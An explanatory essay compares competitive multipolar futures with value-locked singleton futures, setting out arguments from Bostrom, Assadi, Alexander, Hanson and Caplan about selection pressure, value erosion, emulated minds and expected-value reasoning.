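# Competitive multipolar futures and value-locked singleton futures: which would be better?

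## What is being compared

Writers on the long-term future often contrast two conditions in which civilisation might settle. In a competitive multipolar future, there are several independent powers, none able to overrule the rest, and rivalry between them largely decides which ways of life and which values spread. In a value-locked singleton future, a single decision-maker has power over everyone else and permanently imposes one set of values. Judging which would be better requires moral philosophy, since the answer depends on what makes an outcome good. It also draws on economics, evolutionary theory and international relations, because much of what is good or bad in either future would come from how it works. The comparison covers millions of years or more and may extend to other star systems.

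### Singletons

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. Its domain is everything within its reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed elsewhere in the solar system. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

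The obvious example of a singleton is a world government, whether a democratic republic or a dictatorship. Bostrom also counts a superintelligent machine, if nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans. A civilisation whose members had all come to accept the same basic values would be a singleton too, perhaps even without a government, because Bostrom counts the shared values and the people who hold them as an "agency" in a broad sense. His examples also include a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose a moral code requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread until everyone lives by it. It would then be a singleton if it were detailed enough to coordinate what the whole world does.

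Bostrom allows for good, bad and neutral singletons under this definition. A minimal singleton might be a machine that guarantees security, enforces a few background conditions and otherwise interferes so little that people hardly notice it. A singleton might also contain an enormous variety of people with unrelated aims, as a liberal state does today. Singletons share only the ability to solve global coordination problems, and Bostrom bases his argument for wanting one on that ability. Objections to rigid bureaucracy or tyranny therefore apply only to some singletons.

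### How many powers, and whether values can change

The number of powers is a separate question from whether the values that guide the future can still change, though discussions often conflate the two. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Value lock-in* defines the term as a state in which nobody can any longer change the values that determine the long-term future.

That wording is slightly too strong. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that works on the long-term effects of advanced AI, points out that some central cases of lock-in involve people who could change course but never will. A ruler who can revise the laws but never wants to fixes the future about as firmly as one who cannot revise them. The essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which is based on uncertainty. Before lock-in, powerful actors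 might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever leave it. On this definition, lock-in comes in degrees, and the values that persist may even include a procedure for their own revision. The value-locked singleton is at the strong end of this scale, where neither later reflection nor later events change the goals that guide the future.

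A single power does not guarantee lock-in. Forethought notes that even a global dictator might later give up power or think hard about moral questions, though it considers long reflection less likely under a dictator, who never has to face an opposing argument. Lock-in is also possible with several powers. If defence becomes much easier than attack and stays that way, each power can keep what it holds indefinitely. Star systems might be this easy to defend, in which case the first division of them could last as long as anyone is there to hold them. If the holders also never die, or can design successors who share their values exactly, their values stay fixed too.

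So there are four combinations:

| | Values fixed for good | Values still open to change |
|---|---|---|
| One power | Locked singleton: a world regime that enforces one constitution for ever | Self-revising singleton: a world republic that can reconsider its own aims |
| Several powers | Fixed shares and values: powers safe behind strong defences, each with values that never change | Open competition: rival powers whose values shift as some gain ground and others lose it |

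A value-locked singleton and open competition differ both in how many powers there are and in whether values can change, so an argument about one difference can easily seem to settle the whole comparison. The fear that a locked singleton's founders would be morally mistaken is about permanence, and a singleton that could revise its values would ease much of that fear. Such revision would not address the fear that its subjects would have nowhere to flee, because there would still be only one power. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as many ways of life under common rules.

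Both kinds of future include disasters. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, discusses existential catastrophe, which covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its examples of catastrophe without extinction include a stable global totalitarian regime and an evolutionary process that gradually destroys everything of value. Pleasant versions of both futures are just as easy to imagine, and comparing the best version of one with the worst version of the other proves little.

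### Futures that nobody chose

Open competition may lead to what Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, calls an evolutionary future. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023) defines this as a future in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

The main historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. As these populations grew, they came into conflict with hunter-gatherers over land and tended to win. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of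 the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody had made a decision. Stone Age people had no means of choosing between the two ways of life on a global scale. There is little evidence of what they would have chosen, since they left no record of their opinions, and Assadi offers the story only as a plausible reading of the archaeology and genetics.

The definition of an evolutionary future is narrower than it first looks. A compromise that leaves every party a little dissatisfied still counts as a chosen future if the dominant actors would have accepted it at the start. Competition set up on purpose, as when a government lets firms compete for customers, does not make a future evolutionary either. The relevant preferences are those that people held beforehand, so later approval of a future does not show that anyone chose it. In the Hear This Idea interview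 *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi expects that whoever lives in the eventual world will probably find it reasonable, because many arrangements work better when participants like them.

An "evolutionary" future is also not bad by definition. Assadi leaves open how good such a future would be, and notes that the present world contains many good things though it is largely a product of evolution. An evolutionary future is not quite the same as a competitive multipolar one, because "evolutionary" describes a result, while "competitive multipolar" describes how power is distributed and what rivalry decides. Rivalry might, by luck, lead to a future that people would gladly have chosen.

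Assadi describes two routes to an evolutionary future. In the first, competition may produce a stable equilibrium. If technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that are most advantageous at that final level may stay dominant forever. In the second, competition may change what the actors want, so that if they later gain the power to choose, they choose with values that competition has already shaped. The first route complicates the table a little, because a world can begin in open competition and end up as static as any constitution could make it. Its values are then "open to change" only in the sense that nothing except competition keeps them fixed.

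The modern world does not look much like this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks does some harm to their economies, yet no competitor has wiped them out. Assadi answers that the slack may be temporary. Income per head is now far above subsistence, but if there is a limit to the wealth that people can get from fixed resources, population growth could eventually bring it back down. Technology has also been changing too fast for selection to take full effect at any one level, and that would no longer hold if progress slowed. These arguments are reasons not to rule out the slack disappearing, but they don't show that it is likely. The population argument is the weaker one, since Assadi grants in the interview that long-run population growth is still open to debate.

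### Three safeguards and a minimum probability

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. If it could police space, it could assign property rights there, so territory would not simply go to whoever sacrificed most to grab it.

Strong coordination among many powers could do the same without a ruler. Assadi borrows an example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, were at risk of overfishing, so they limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots, drew lots for starting positions, and each moved along one spot every day. They didn't need an outside authority to enforce the scheme, because any fisher who found someone else in their spot for the day had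 good reason to object.

A strong defensive advantage would remove the need for agreement, because a group that cannot be conquered can ignore what its rivals do. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will similarly put groups of galaxies out of each other's reach.

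These are ways out of the open-competition corner of the table. World government leads to one of the singletons. Strong defence leads towards fixed shares. Coordination keeps several powers, but competition between them no longer decides the most important outcomes.

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three safeguards are missing, then its probability must be at least the probability that all three are missing. Write E for an evolutionary future, G for a world government, C for strong coordination and D for a strong defensive advantage, and read the upright bar as "given". Then:

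P(E) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C)

As an illustration, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that no world government forms, a 0.5 chance that coordination then fails as well, and a 0.5 chance that defence gives no lasting protection either. An evolutionary future is then at least 15 per cent likely (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15). The second and third probabilities must be conditional on the earlier failures because the safeguards are not independent. Powers that have failed to form a world government may, for the same reasons, be bad at making treaties.

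The remaining 85 per cent is the probability that at least one of the conditions holds. Each condition makes it possible for humanity to choose its future but doesn't ensure that it will, and in the interview Assadi is sympathetic to the view that a world government would simply mess up. If the conditions failed in a fifth of the cases where at least one held, the total would rise to 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.32. Other corrections lower the figure. Assadi would multiply it by the probability that humanity does not first go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI, so a 10 per cent chance of such a disaster would turn 0.15 into 0.135. Assadi also recommends counting only irreversible outcomes in the multiplication. A world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for a tiny part of the time left to life on Earth.

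Assadi puts the lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future at about one in ten, with little confidence. The structure of the calculation is more useful than that number. To get the bound below 1 per cent, a person has to be about 80 per cent sure that each of the three safeguards would work, even if the earlier ones had failed (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). The weakest premise is that nothing else could prevent an evolutionary future. Anyone who thinks there is a fourth safeguard would need to lower the bound.

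### What "better" means

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Total utilitarianism includes one of the simplest, which says that the outcome with the larger sum of everyone's wellbeing is better. On that theory, ten happy people are better than nine who are equally happy. Someone who also values variety might prefer nine very different lives to ten identical ones.

Since nobody knows how either future would turn out, the comparison also needs a way of handling risk. The usual one is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a similar example, in which a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered weapons this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control and the loss of cultural and moral diversity would make the future 5 per cent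 less valuable at every later time. If the future without such a government is worth 100 when humanity survives, and extinction is worth 0, then going without the government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, and forming it has an expected value of 95. The safer option is therefore worse in this example, but it would be better if the risk of extinction without the government were 10 per cent.

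A great deal then depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, equally well used, make twice the value: two galaxies full of flourishing people are worth exactly twice as much as one. On a bounded view, value rises towards a ceiling, and each further addition counts for less. *Beyond Existential Risk* expresses one such view by the formula

V = f(sum of everyone's wellbeing)

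where f always increases but never passes an upper limit. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a function of this kind, with a limit of 1. If one galaxy of flourishing people supplies one unit of wellbeing, its value is tanh(1), about 0.76. A second galaxy raises the value only to tanh(2), about 0.96.

Now suppose someone must choose between one such galaxy for certain and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of two and a 40 per cent chance of nothing. On a linear view they should gamble, since 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 is more than 1, but on this bounded view they should refuse, since the gamble's expected value is 0.6 × 0.96, or about 0.58, and the certain galaxy is worth 0.76.

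Common sense seems to support the bounded view. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any one time, free, wonderfully happy and at peace, on an Earth restored to natural health. Most people would feel that such a world already has a large part of all possible value, and would not trade it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. But the bounded view supports that intuition only if the bound is low. If the same galaxy supplied only a hundredth of a unit of wellbeing on the tanh scale, a second one would almost exactly double the value, and someone with the bounded view would take the 60 per cent gamble too.

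## The case for a singleton

The main argument for a singleton is that free competition could eventually eliminate everything that makes the future worth having, and that only a power without rivals could prevent this. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) rejects the idea that evolution inevitably leads to higher and more worthwhile forms of life. Evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while gradually removing every kind of being that people care about.

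### Two bad endings

In one such future, which Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", people hand over their thinking to programs that are not conscious. *Ems Evolve* (2017), a blog post about computer emulations of human brains, shows how gradual this could be. Someone lets a GPS find the way today and an AI write their blog tomorrow, and eventually it is hard to tell how much of the person remains. Giving up a millionth of what one cares about to double the rest seems well worth it, and so does the next trade. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes a possible end point as an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it.

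In the other future, minds remain conscious but do almost nothing except work. Minds that spend no time on play, art or idle conversation get more done. Output could keep rising in both futures, so neither would look like decline to an economist.

### How competition could lead there

Bostrom had already published an eleven-step outline of the argument in 2002, which he offered as a suggestive story rather than a proof. It starts with the claim that evolution's path on Earth from simple replicators to human beings is weak evidence of a general tendency toward progress. Only intelligent creatures can ask where evolution leads, so whoever asks will find a history that produced intelligence, however rare such histories are.

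Selection can also make things simpler. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) mentions Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman let copy themselves in test tubes. Spiegelman supplied everything the strands needed for copying, so they no longer had to infect cells. Shorter strands copied faster, and after many rounds the survivors had lost most of their length.

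Human evolution is slow, mainly because generations are at least about fifteen years apart. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly wherever they had the resources. They might also predict which traits selection would favour and change themselves immediately, instead of being gradually replaced by better-adapted rivals.

Bostrom calls agents "hobbyists" if they spend some of their resources on activities that are unproductive, or less productive than they could be. A hobby in this sense might be music or friendship. Other agents, who might be called strivers, spend everything on becoming more competitive.

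Suppose resources yield 2 per cent a year. Strivers reinvest all of it, while hobbyists reinvest nine-tenths and spend the rest on things they value, so their holdings grow by 1.8 per cent. If the two groups start equal, the hobbyists' share of the total falls from a half to about an eighth after a thousand years, and to about 2 per cent after two thousand. No economy could grow this fast for that long, but slower growth would only delay this.

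The hobbyists in this example keep getting richer even as their share of the total shrinks. According to Bostrom, this depends on almost perfect enforcement of property rights, which would be hard to provide across interstellar distances. Without that enforcement, more efficient rivals can take what the hobbyists own, and the hobbyists may die out. Even a shrinking share could be a disaster if nearly all of the universe's resources ended up with agents whose activities had no value.

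### Why regulation would have to reach everyone

Bostrom proposes changing which traits selection favours. In the example, a tax that took a tenth of the strivers' returns would reduce their growth to 1.8 per cent and hold each group's share steady, so being a hobbyist would no longer be a disadvantage.

But if one society levies this tax and its neighbour does not, the first grows at 1.8 per cent and the second, if strivers dominate it, at close to 2 per cent. The society that protects its hobbyists therefore falls behind its neighbour, just as the hobbyists fell behind the strivers. Bostrom concludes that the policy may require a singleton, a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation.

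A discussion under *Superintelligence 18* shows how hard this step is to avoid. One participant proposed treating each family of copied minds as a unit with a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income. Each family would have to support its own members, so one that copied itself recklessly would impoverish only itself. Another participant objected that efficient families would still go after the resources of less efficient ones, through force, hacking, persuasion or politics. The proposer was assuming a monopoly of power that prevented crimes between families, and the critic pointed out that such a monopoly is itself a singleton.

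A singleton that only kept the peace might not be enough. It would save the hobbyists from extinction, but their share would still shrink. To prevent that, the singleton would have to favour some activities over others, so it would need a view about which ones deserve protection.

### Alexander's generalisation

The blogger Scott Alexander extended the argument to institutions and whole societies in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is an ancient god to whom parents are said to have sacrificed their children in return for victory in war. Alexander uses the name for competition that forces people to give up what they value. Someone gains an advantage by sacrificing something they value, and everyone who refuses to do the same loses. In the end, the competitors are in roughly the same relative positions as before, but without what they sacrificed.

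In one of Alexander's examples, rats reach a fertile island and have time to make art. They multiply until food runs short. A sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and loses fewer members in each generation than the others. Eventually no rat makes art, and any group that tries to revive it dies out. This can happen even if no rat dislikes art. Alexander sees the same pattern in arms races and in firms that cut wages because their rivals have.

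There is still plenty of art, which Alexander attributes to four restraints on competition. People have spare resources, physical limits force even the cruellest employer to let workers sleep, people can sometimes coordinate, and some competitions reward those who satisfy human wants. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia, for example, has to please its customers and attract workers, so competition partly serves both groups. A pesticide that harms coffee drinkers without their knowledge would make competition serve customers less well, and a robot that picks coffee more cheaply would remove the need to attract workers.

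Alexander expects technology to wear away the first three restraints. Minds that can copy themselves would soon use up any spare resources, and machines that need no sleep would remove one physical limit. That leaves coordination, which is not enough within one society, because a society that bans harmful competition at home still faces foreign armies, ideas and economic rivals. Alexander proposes a "gardener" over the entire universe, probably a superintelligent machine, to protect human values from competition.

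*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this pessimism depends on treating people as completely selfish, and that niceness would win if we assumed they were 95 per cent selfish. That is a reasonable answer to some of the examples, since neighbours who care a little about each other will find it easier to keep an agreement. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, because if caring about others slows an agent's growth, selection would work against it as it would against any other hobby. Kindness would survive only if its benefits made up for the lost growth, perhaps by making the agent a better partner.

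Alexander's case is weaker on the gardener, which he compares to a monarch who has won every competition and so does not need to compete. Real monarchs have to satisfy the generals and officials they depend on, who might otherwise replace them. A gardener would need a security that no historical ruler has had. Bostrom defines a singleton as having that security, but this does not show that anyone will achieve it.

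### Does selection punish what people value?

The argument so far depends on the fitness landscape, which is the relation between an agent's traits and its success in surviving and multiplying. If the traits people value are also the ones that help agents succeed, competition does no harm. Bostrom's outline concludes only that competition may destroy most of what matters if the landscape is unfavourable. In the 2005 note on singletons, Bostrom writes that there is "no firm reason" to suppose that evolutionary pressures will always push in desirable directions. This is a good answer to anyone who trusts evolution to produce a good future, but it gives no positive reason to expect a bad one.

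Humans and other primates play because playing helped their ancestors survive, so selection has at least once produced something that people now treasure. Bostrom answers that this is weak evidence about the future, since the activities that help digital minds compete could be quite different and might not involve consciousness. That is a fair objection, but competition among digital minds could also favor valuable things that nobody has thought of yet.

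It is also unclear how bad a future of constant work would be. *Superintelligence 18* lists reasons why digital workers might be happy: selection would probably favour minds that liked their jobs, happiness might make them work harder, and they would not suffer injuries. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in the notes, thinks people are too quick to disown such descendants. Foragers often strongly criticised the farmers who lived near them, and farmers criticised industrial society. Hanson accepts that people might still reject these descendants, but wants them to study the descendants' lives before deciding.

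This reply works much better against the future of constant work than against the Mindless Outsourcers, who would have no point of view to study. The Mindless Outsourcers' future requires that consciousness uses substantial resources and is unnecessary. Nobody knows whether either is true, and the case for a singleton is strongest for people who think both probably are.

Writers also disagree about how strictly selection enforces the landscape. *Evolution and Freedom* points out that evolution removes harmful behaviour without producing pure fitness-maximisers, and *The Selfish Machine* argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. But foresight could also speed up selection, if agents gave up their hobbies as soon as they saw that agents with hobbies would be outcompeted.

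Some of the loss might happen without competition. A person who lets a GPS find the way may do so just for convenience. A singleton would not automatically stop people from outsourcing one ability after another until nothing of them is left. It would have to forbid such outsourcing or persuade people against it.

### From some singleton to a good one

Even if the landscape is unfavourable, a singleton might not be necessary. Assadi notes that groups whose values put them at a competitive disadvantage could compete as hard as anyone for a while, then pursue those values once strong defences had made them safe. In the earlier example, a patient hobbyist would reinvest the full 2 per cent until the race was over. This requires the groups to be willing to give up present consumption for benefits in the far future, and the race to end. If both conditions hold, competition need not remove their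 values.

The claim that only a singleton could help is also easier to defend the more broadly "singleton" is defined. Even a self-enforcing moral code would count, and the 2004 paper's proposal is a "globally coordinated policy". With so broad a definition, the argument supports a binding worldwide agreement on competition as much as a world government.

The need for some singleton doesn't show that a likely one would be good. Suppose a good singleton is worth 100 and a bad one 0. If competition were certain to produce a world worth 0, any chance of a good singleton would justify the risk. But if competition is equally likely to produce a world worth 80 or 0, its expected value is 40, and a singleton is the better bet only if its probability of being good is above 0.4. If a bad singleton is worse than nothing, at −50, the required probability rises to 0.6, because 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 =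 40. The argument from evolution is mostly about how good competition would be, so it doesn't establish how likely a singleton is to be good.

Bostrom recognises that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a state ruins its economy, other states may overtake it, its people may leave, and better-run neighbours may inspire reform. A singleton has no neighbours, so none of these checks would apply. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this risk by deliberately maintaining different societies within itself. However, a bad singleton would have no reason to do so, even though the protection would be most useful there.

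The argument for a singleton does not show that its values should be permanent. The singleton must keep the power to prevent destructive competition, because otherwise that competition would start again. But a singleton that taxed strivers to protect music could later decide that some other activity deserved the money more. Locking its values as well requires a separate reason, such as a fear that the singleton would otherwise lose good values over time.

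### Two cautions about intervening

Assadi raises two doubts about acting on this argument. Both concern "value erosion", the political scientist Allan Dafoe's term for the existential risk that an evolutionary future might pose. One doubt is that value erosion may be very hard to prevent. Assadi measures the tractability of the problem as

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion | an effort to stop it)

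If a serious effort would lower the probability from 30 per cent to 29 per cent, the tractability is one percentage point. Assadi suspects that this figure is lower than it is for more acute risks. People who think that competition shapes history and that decisions matter little have the most reason to fear value erosion, but they should also expect their own decisions to matter little.

One reply is that past decisions may have been weak because people lacked the technology to enforce them. For most of history, nobody could have run a world government. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems might preserve a complex set of values indefinitely, because they need not age, can correct errors in their stored data, and can return to an earlier version if their goals drift. Timing may also matter. Bostrom thought in 2002 that the process might be difficult or impossible to halt once it had begun,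 and that preventing it might be the only feasible protection. These points make the problem look less hopeless, but they depend on technology that might equally promote competition.

Assadi also worries that trying to stop value erosion could bring about a global tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no outside society doing better, and could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because it is easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threaten the regime. If an effort lowered the risk of value erosion by one percentage point but raised the risk of an equally bad tyranny by two percentage points, it would do more harm than good.

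Assadi replies that we should seek coordination between many powers before seeking a world government, but grants that a world government could reduce other risks. This seems the better way to begin, but it depends on promises that powerful parties cannot easily break. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40, but the first country, now stronger, might later demand more.

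Each party could deposit a large sum that it would lose if it broke the agreement. The parties might also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce the agreement without further orders. Assadi warns that each side would then have to trust the shared design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest to expert judges but secretly cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had never built.

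## The case for open competition

Robin Hanson accepts much of Bostrom's account of the effects of selection but would still let competition continue. He expects competition to change human values so much that people alive today would find them strange and disturbing. But our own values would have seemed strange to our ancestors, and Hanson thinks a power strong enough to stop the change would do more harm than good.

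### Values that came from selection

People who fear that competition will destroy our values usually judge the future by those values, but Hanson points out that selection produced them too. *Our Past*, a collection of his blog posts, describes how farming changed foragers. Foragers shared food, disliked bragging and orders, and spent more time on music and dance. Farming demanded longer, duller work and much more self-control, and farmers used religion, honour and shame to push one another into it. As industry has made people richer, they have drifted back toward forager ways, with less cruelty and looser sexual rules, though they still accept ranking and orders at work. On this account, someone who fears that competition will take away leisure and equality is defending values that farmers largely gave up and that wealth has only recently revived.

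Hanson's essay "This is the Dreamtime" adds that the present is unusual because wealth protects people from the consequences of holding false beliefs and acting on values that do nothing for their survival. His later post "Dreamtime Social Games" repeats the essay's prediction that our descendants will remember this as the era when people were most able to believe "crazy non-adaptive things" and act on them. Poorer descendants would have less room for such beliefs.

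Bryan Caplan doubts that people have changed so much. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he finds Shakespeare's characters and the ancient Roman historians at least as believable as modern ones. Hanson answers that little in *The Age of Em* depends on this point. But it matters more to the case for open competition, because if human nature has stayed nearly constant, history has no example of people living happily with values as alien as the ones Hanson predicts.

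Evolution favours creatures that leave more descendants in the long run, but human brains pursue this through a jumble of habits and desires that we barely understand. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know plainly that what they value is having more descendants, because a simple goal is easier to apply in unfamiliar surroundings. Government would not by itself prevent this. If a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at influencing it, and under an autocrat it would favour people who were good at gaining the autocrat's approval. This is a problem for Bostrom's proposal, because a singleton that taxed strivers to protect hobbyists would give everyone a reason to become good at qualifying as a hobbyist.

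In *More On Evolved Values*, Hanson partly retreats. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression, and argues that people profess values partly to show who their allies are. Descendants in different coalitions would therefore keep professing different values, and these might look more like ours than he had thought. This is limited comfort, because their actions would still serve their long-term influence.

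Hanson thinks the only way to avoid this outcome is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. A government over the whole civilisation would have to enforce this, and it would work only until the civilisation met aliens who had not done the same. Hanson also suspects that a civilisation that restricted evolution would slowly rot, and concludes that the attempt is not worthwhile. That conclusion depends on how bad the alternative is, which *On Evolved Values* does not try to measure. Someone who expected the alternative to be Bostrom's Mindless Outsourcers would accept considerable decline to avoid it.

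Hanson also asks altruists whether civilisation is better off with more altruistic acts now and fewer later. Someone who builds a useful bridge helps other people, but if the effort leaves the builder with fewer descendants or imitators than rivals have, fewer people will build bridges in the future. The question is a good one when the altruist could wait or find a way to help that required less sacrifice. But if altruists could survive only by never helping anyone, there would be little point in preserving altruism.

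None of this shows that the values selection favours are good. The philosopher Agnes Callard presses Hanson on this point in their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting, arguing that having a goal partly means that something seems good to you. Hanson replies that evolution gave people those impressions too. That may be true, but it does not tell anyone which impressions to trust. If our values are discredited because selection produced them, our descendants' values are equally discredited, and nobody can justifiably call their world good. Otherwise, we can go on judging their world by our own values. Hanson's history is a reason to be humble about our values and to expect later people to approve of theirs, but it does not show that those people will be right.

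Some changes in values may be harmless. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a debate in which one participant was happy for people's tastes in food to change, as long as they still valued having food they liked. Much of the historical change that Hanson describes might be like this. The predicted change goes deeper, because creatures that valued only their descendants would care about enjoying food only to the extent that it helped them have more descendants.

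### The Age of Em

Hanson's most detailed picture of a competitive future is the book *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, or emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain and reproducing its connections. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) explains the economics. A company that needs a thousand programmers could make a thousand copies of one very good programmer, so wages would fall to about the cost of renting the hardware an em runs on. There might be trillions of ems, nearly all of them copies of a few exceptionally productive people, and most would spend much of their time working.

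An em on subsistence wages would live better than any human on subsistence wages ever has. Ems need not go hungry or fall ill, and a virtual penthouse costs almost nothing. Hanson also expects most of their jobs to be at least modestly challenging, and thinks poverty would hurt less when nearly everyone else was poor too. An em could even retire on very little money. In Alexander's example, a year at normal speed costs an em $100. An em with $10 in savings could invest it at 1 per cent and use the ten cents of yearly interest to run at a thousandth of normal speed for ever, although it would experience only about one week every twenty years.

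On a total utilitarian view, such a world could be enormously valuable or catastrophic, depending on whether the average em's life would be worth living. Suppose ten billion people have an average wellbeing of 50, for a total of 500 billion. Two trillion ems with a wellbeing of 1, whose lives were barely worth living, would have a total of 2 trillion. If their wellbeing were −1 instead, the total would be −2 trillion.

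Some of the arrangements in Alexander's review make this hard to judge. One em might spend every day on holiday while its employer made a thousand copies of it each morning, worked them for twenty-four hours and deleted them. Every copy would remember a life of constant holidays, but on any given day 99.9 per cent of the ems would be at work and soon to be deleted. Hanson expects ems to be as relaxed about this as they would be about forgetting an afternoon. However, the ems who volunteered would be those who already felt that way, so their calm would be poor evidence that deletion did them no harm.

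Caplan thinks Hanson makes the ems' lives sound far too good. In his view, employers would want to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and could also threaten ems with pain or death. Hanson had argued that pain must be a poor motivator because modern employers rarely use it. Caplan answers that free workers would quit if their employers tried. Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit, built the bomb under fear of execution if they failed.

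In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson grants that ems might be slaves but sees no good reason to expect that most would be. Most people in history have not been slaves, even when competition was strong. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and Hanson thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody would torture to make them work better. This is decent evidence about creative work, but it comes mainly from people who are free to leave, so it doesn't fully answer Caplan.

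Much of their disagreement rests on this premise. When Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, Caplan judged it about 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted that Caplan had rejected twelve of nineteen usable claims, six of them only because he took ems to be literally robot-like. Hanson asked for any study that found robot-like workers, or tortured slaves, to be the most productive in modern jobs. They also disagree about consciousness, which no such study could settle. Hanson reports that Caplan does not believe robots can be conscious. If Caplan is right about that, the ems add nothing to the total, however cheerfully they behave.

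Alexander objects that competitors would edit people as well as copy them. Researchers could remove ems' interest in sex and give them stimulants until they neither thought nor wanted to think about anything except their work. Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between that world and an economy of unconscious machines.

Hanson replies in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrates how useful the human mind already is. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love and friendship help people build the relationships their work depends on. These traits helped our ancestors compete, and Hanson expects employers to adapt them because replacing them would mean designing a mind from scratch. Hanson adds that Alexander, a psychiatrist and prolific writer, is the sort of person an em economy would copy, and that he seems to see value only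 in leisure. This last point misses Alexander's objection, because he is worried about minds that can think only about the task in front of them, and a busy psychiatrist does not have that kind of mind.

The rest of the reply is reasonable for the early years, when nobody would know how to redesign a mind, but it becomes weaker as knowledge grows. A reader pointed out under Hanson's post that an em doing the same work with 10 per cent less processing power could take over an industry through its copies, so research into such improvements would be very profitable. Traits that survive because they are useful would last only until someone found a cheaper substitute.

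The age of em might last only a year or two of human time, and Hanson offers no assurances about what would follow. Caplan objects that even this period is long for fast ems, who would live through thousands of years in one human year. Suppose each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property. Over a hundred generations, which might pass within that year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. After a second year it is about 63 per cent. When Hanson answered that ordinary humans had only "a reasonable hope" of keeping their wealth, Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that the argument implied much worse. The calculation assumes that the risk never falls as the generations pass, and Caplan, who expects ems to be docile, doesn't predict this outcome. But it shows how little we can learn from the age of em about a future lasting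 millions of years. If the ems' lives were good, that would count in favour of the first stage of such a future, which competition would already be changing.

### Competition as a way of finding out

One can also defend competition without predicting what it will produce. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people should be free to conduct "experiments of living" as long as they do not harm others. His reasons were that nobody knows in advance which ways of life are best, and that people differ enough that no single one is likely to suit them all. Everyone can then learn from the results. A power that permanently fixed one way of life would end the experiments before most possibilities had been tried.

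The economist Friedrich Hayek made a related argument about markets. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagines that tin has become scarce. Its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. No planner could gather everything these people know about their own circumstances. Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He argued that competition between firms is useful because nobody knows beforehand which products or methods will turn out best, just as a race is worth holding only if we don't already know who will win.

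Both arguments work well for firms and customs, where someone can judge the result. If a restaurant serves bad food, its customers can tell without relying on the restaurant's opinion, and they go elsewhere. Mill's experiments also need people who can compare two ways of life and freely choose between them.

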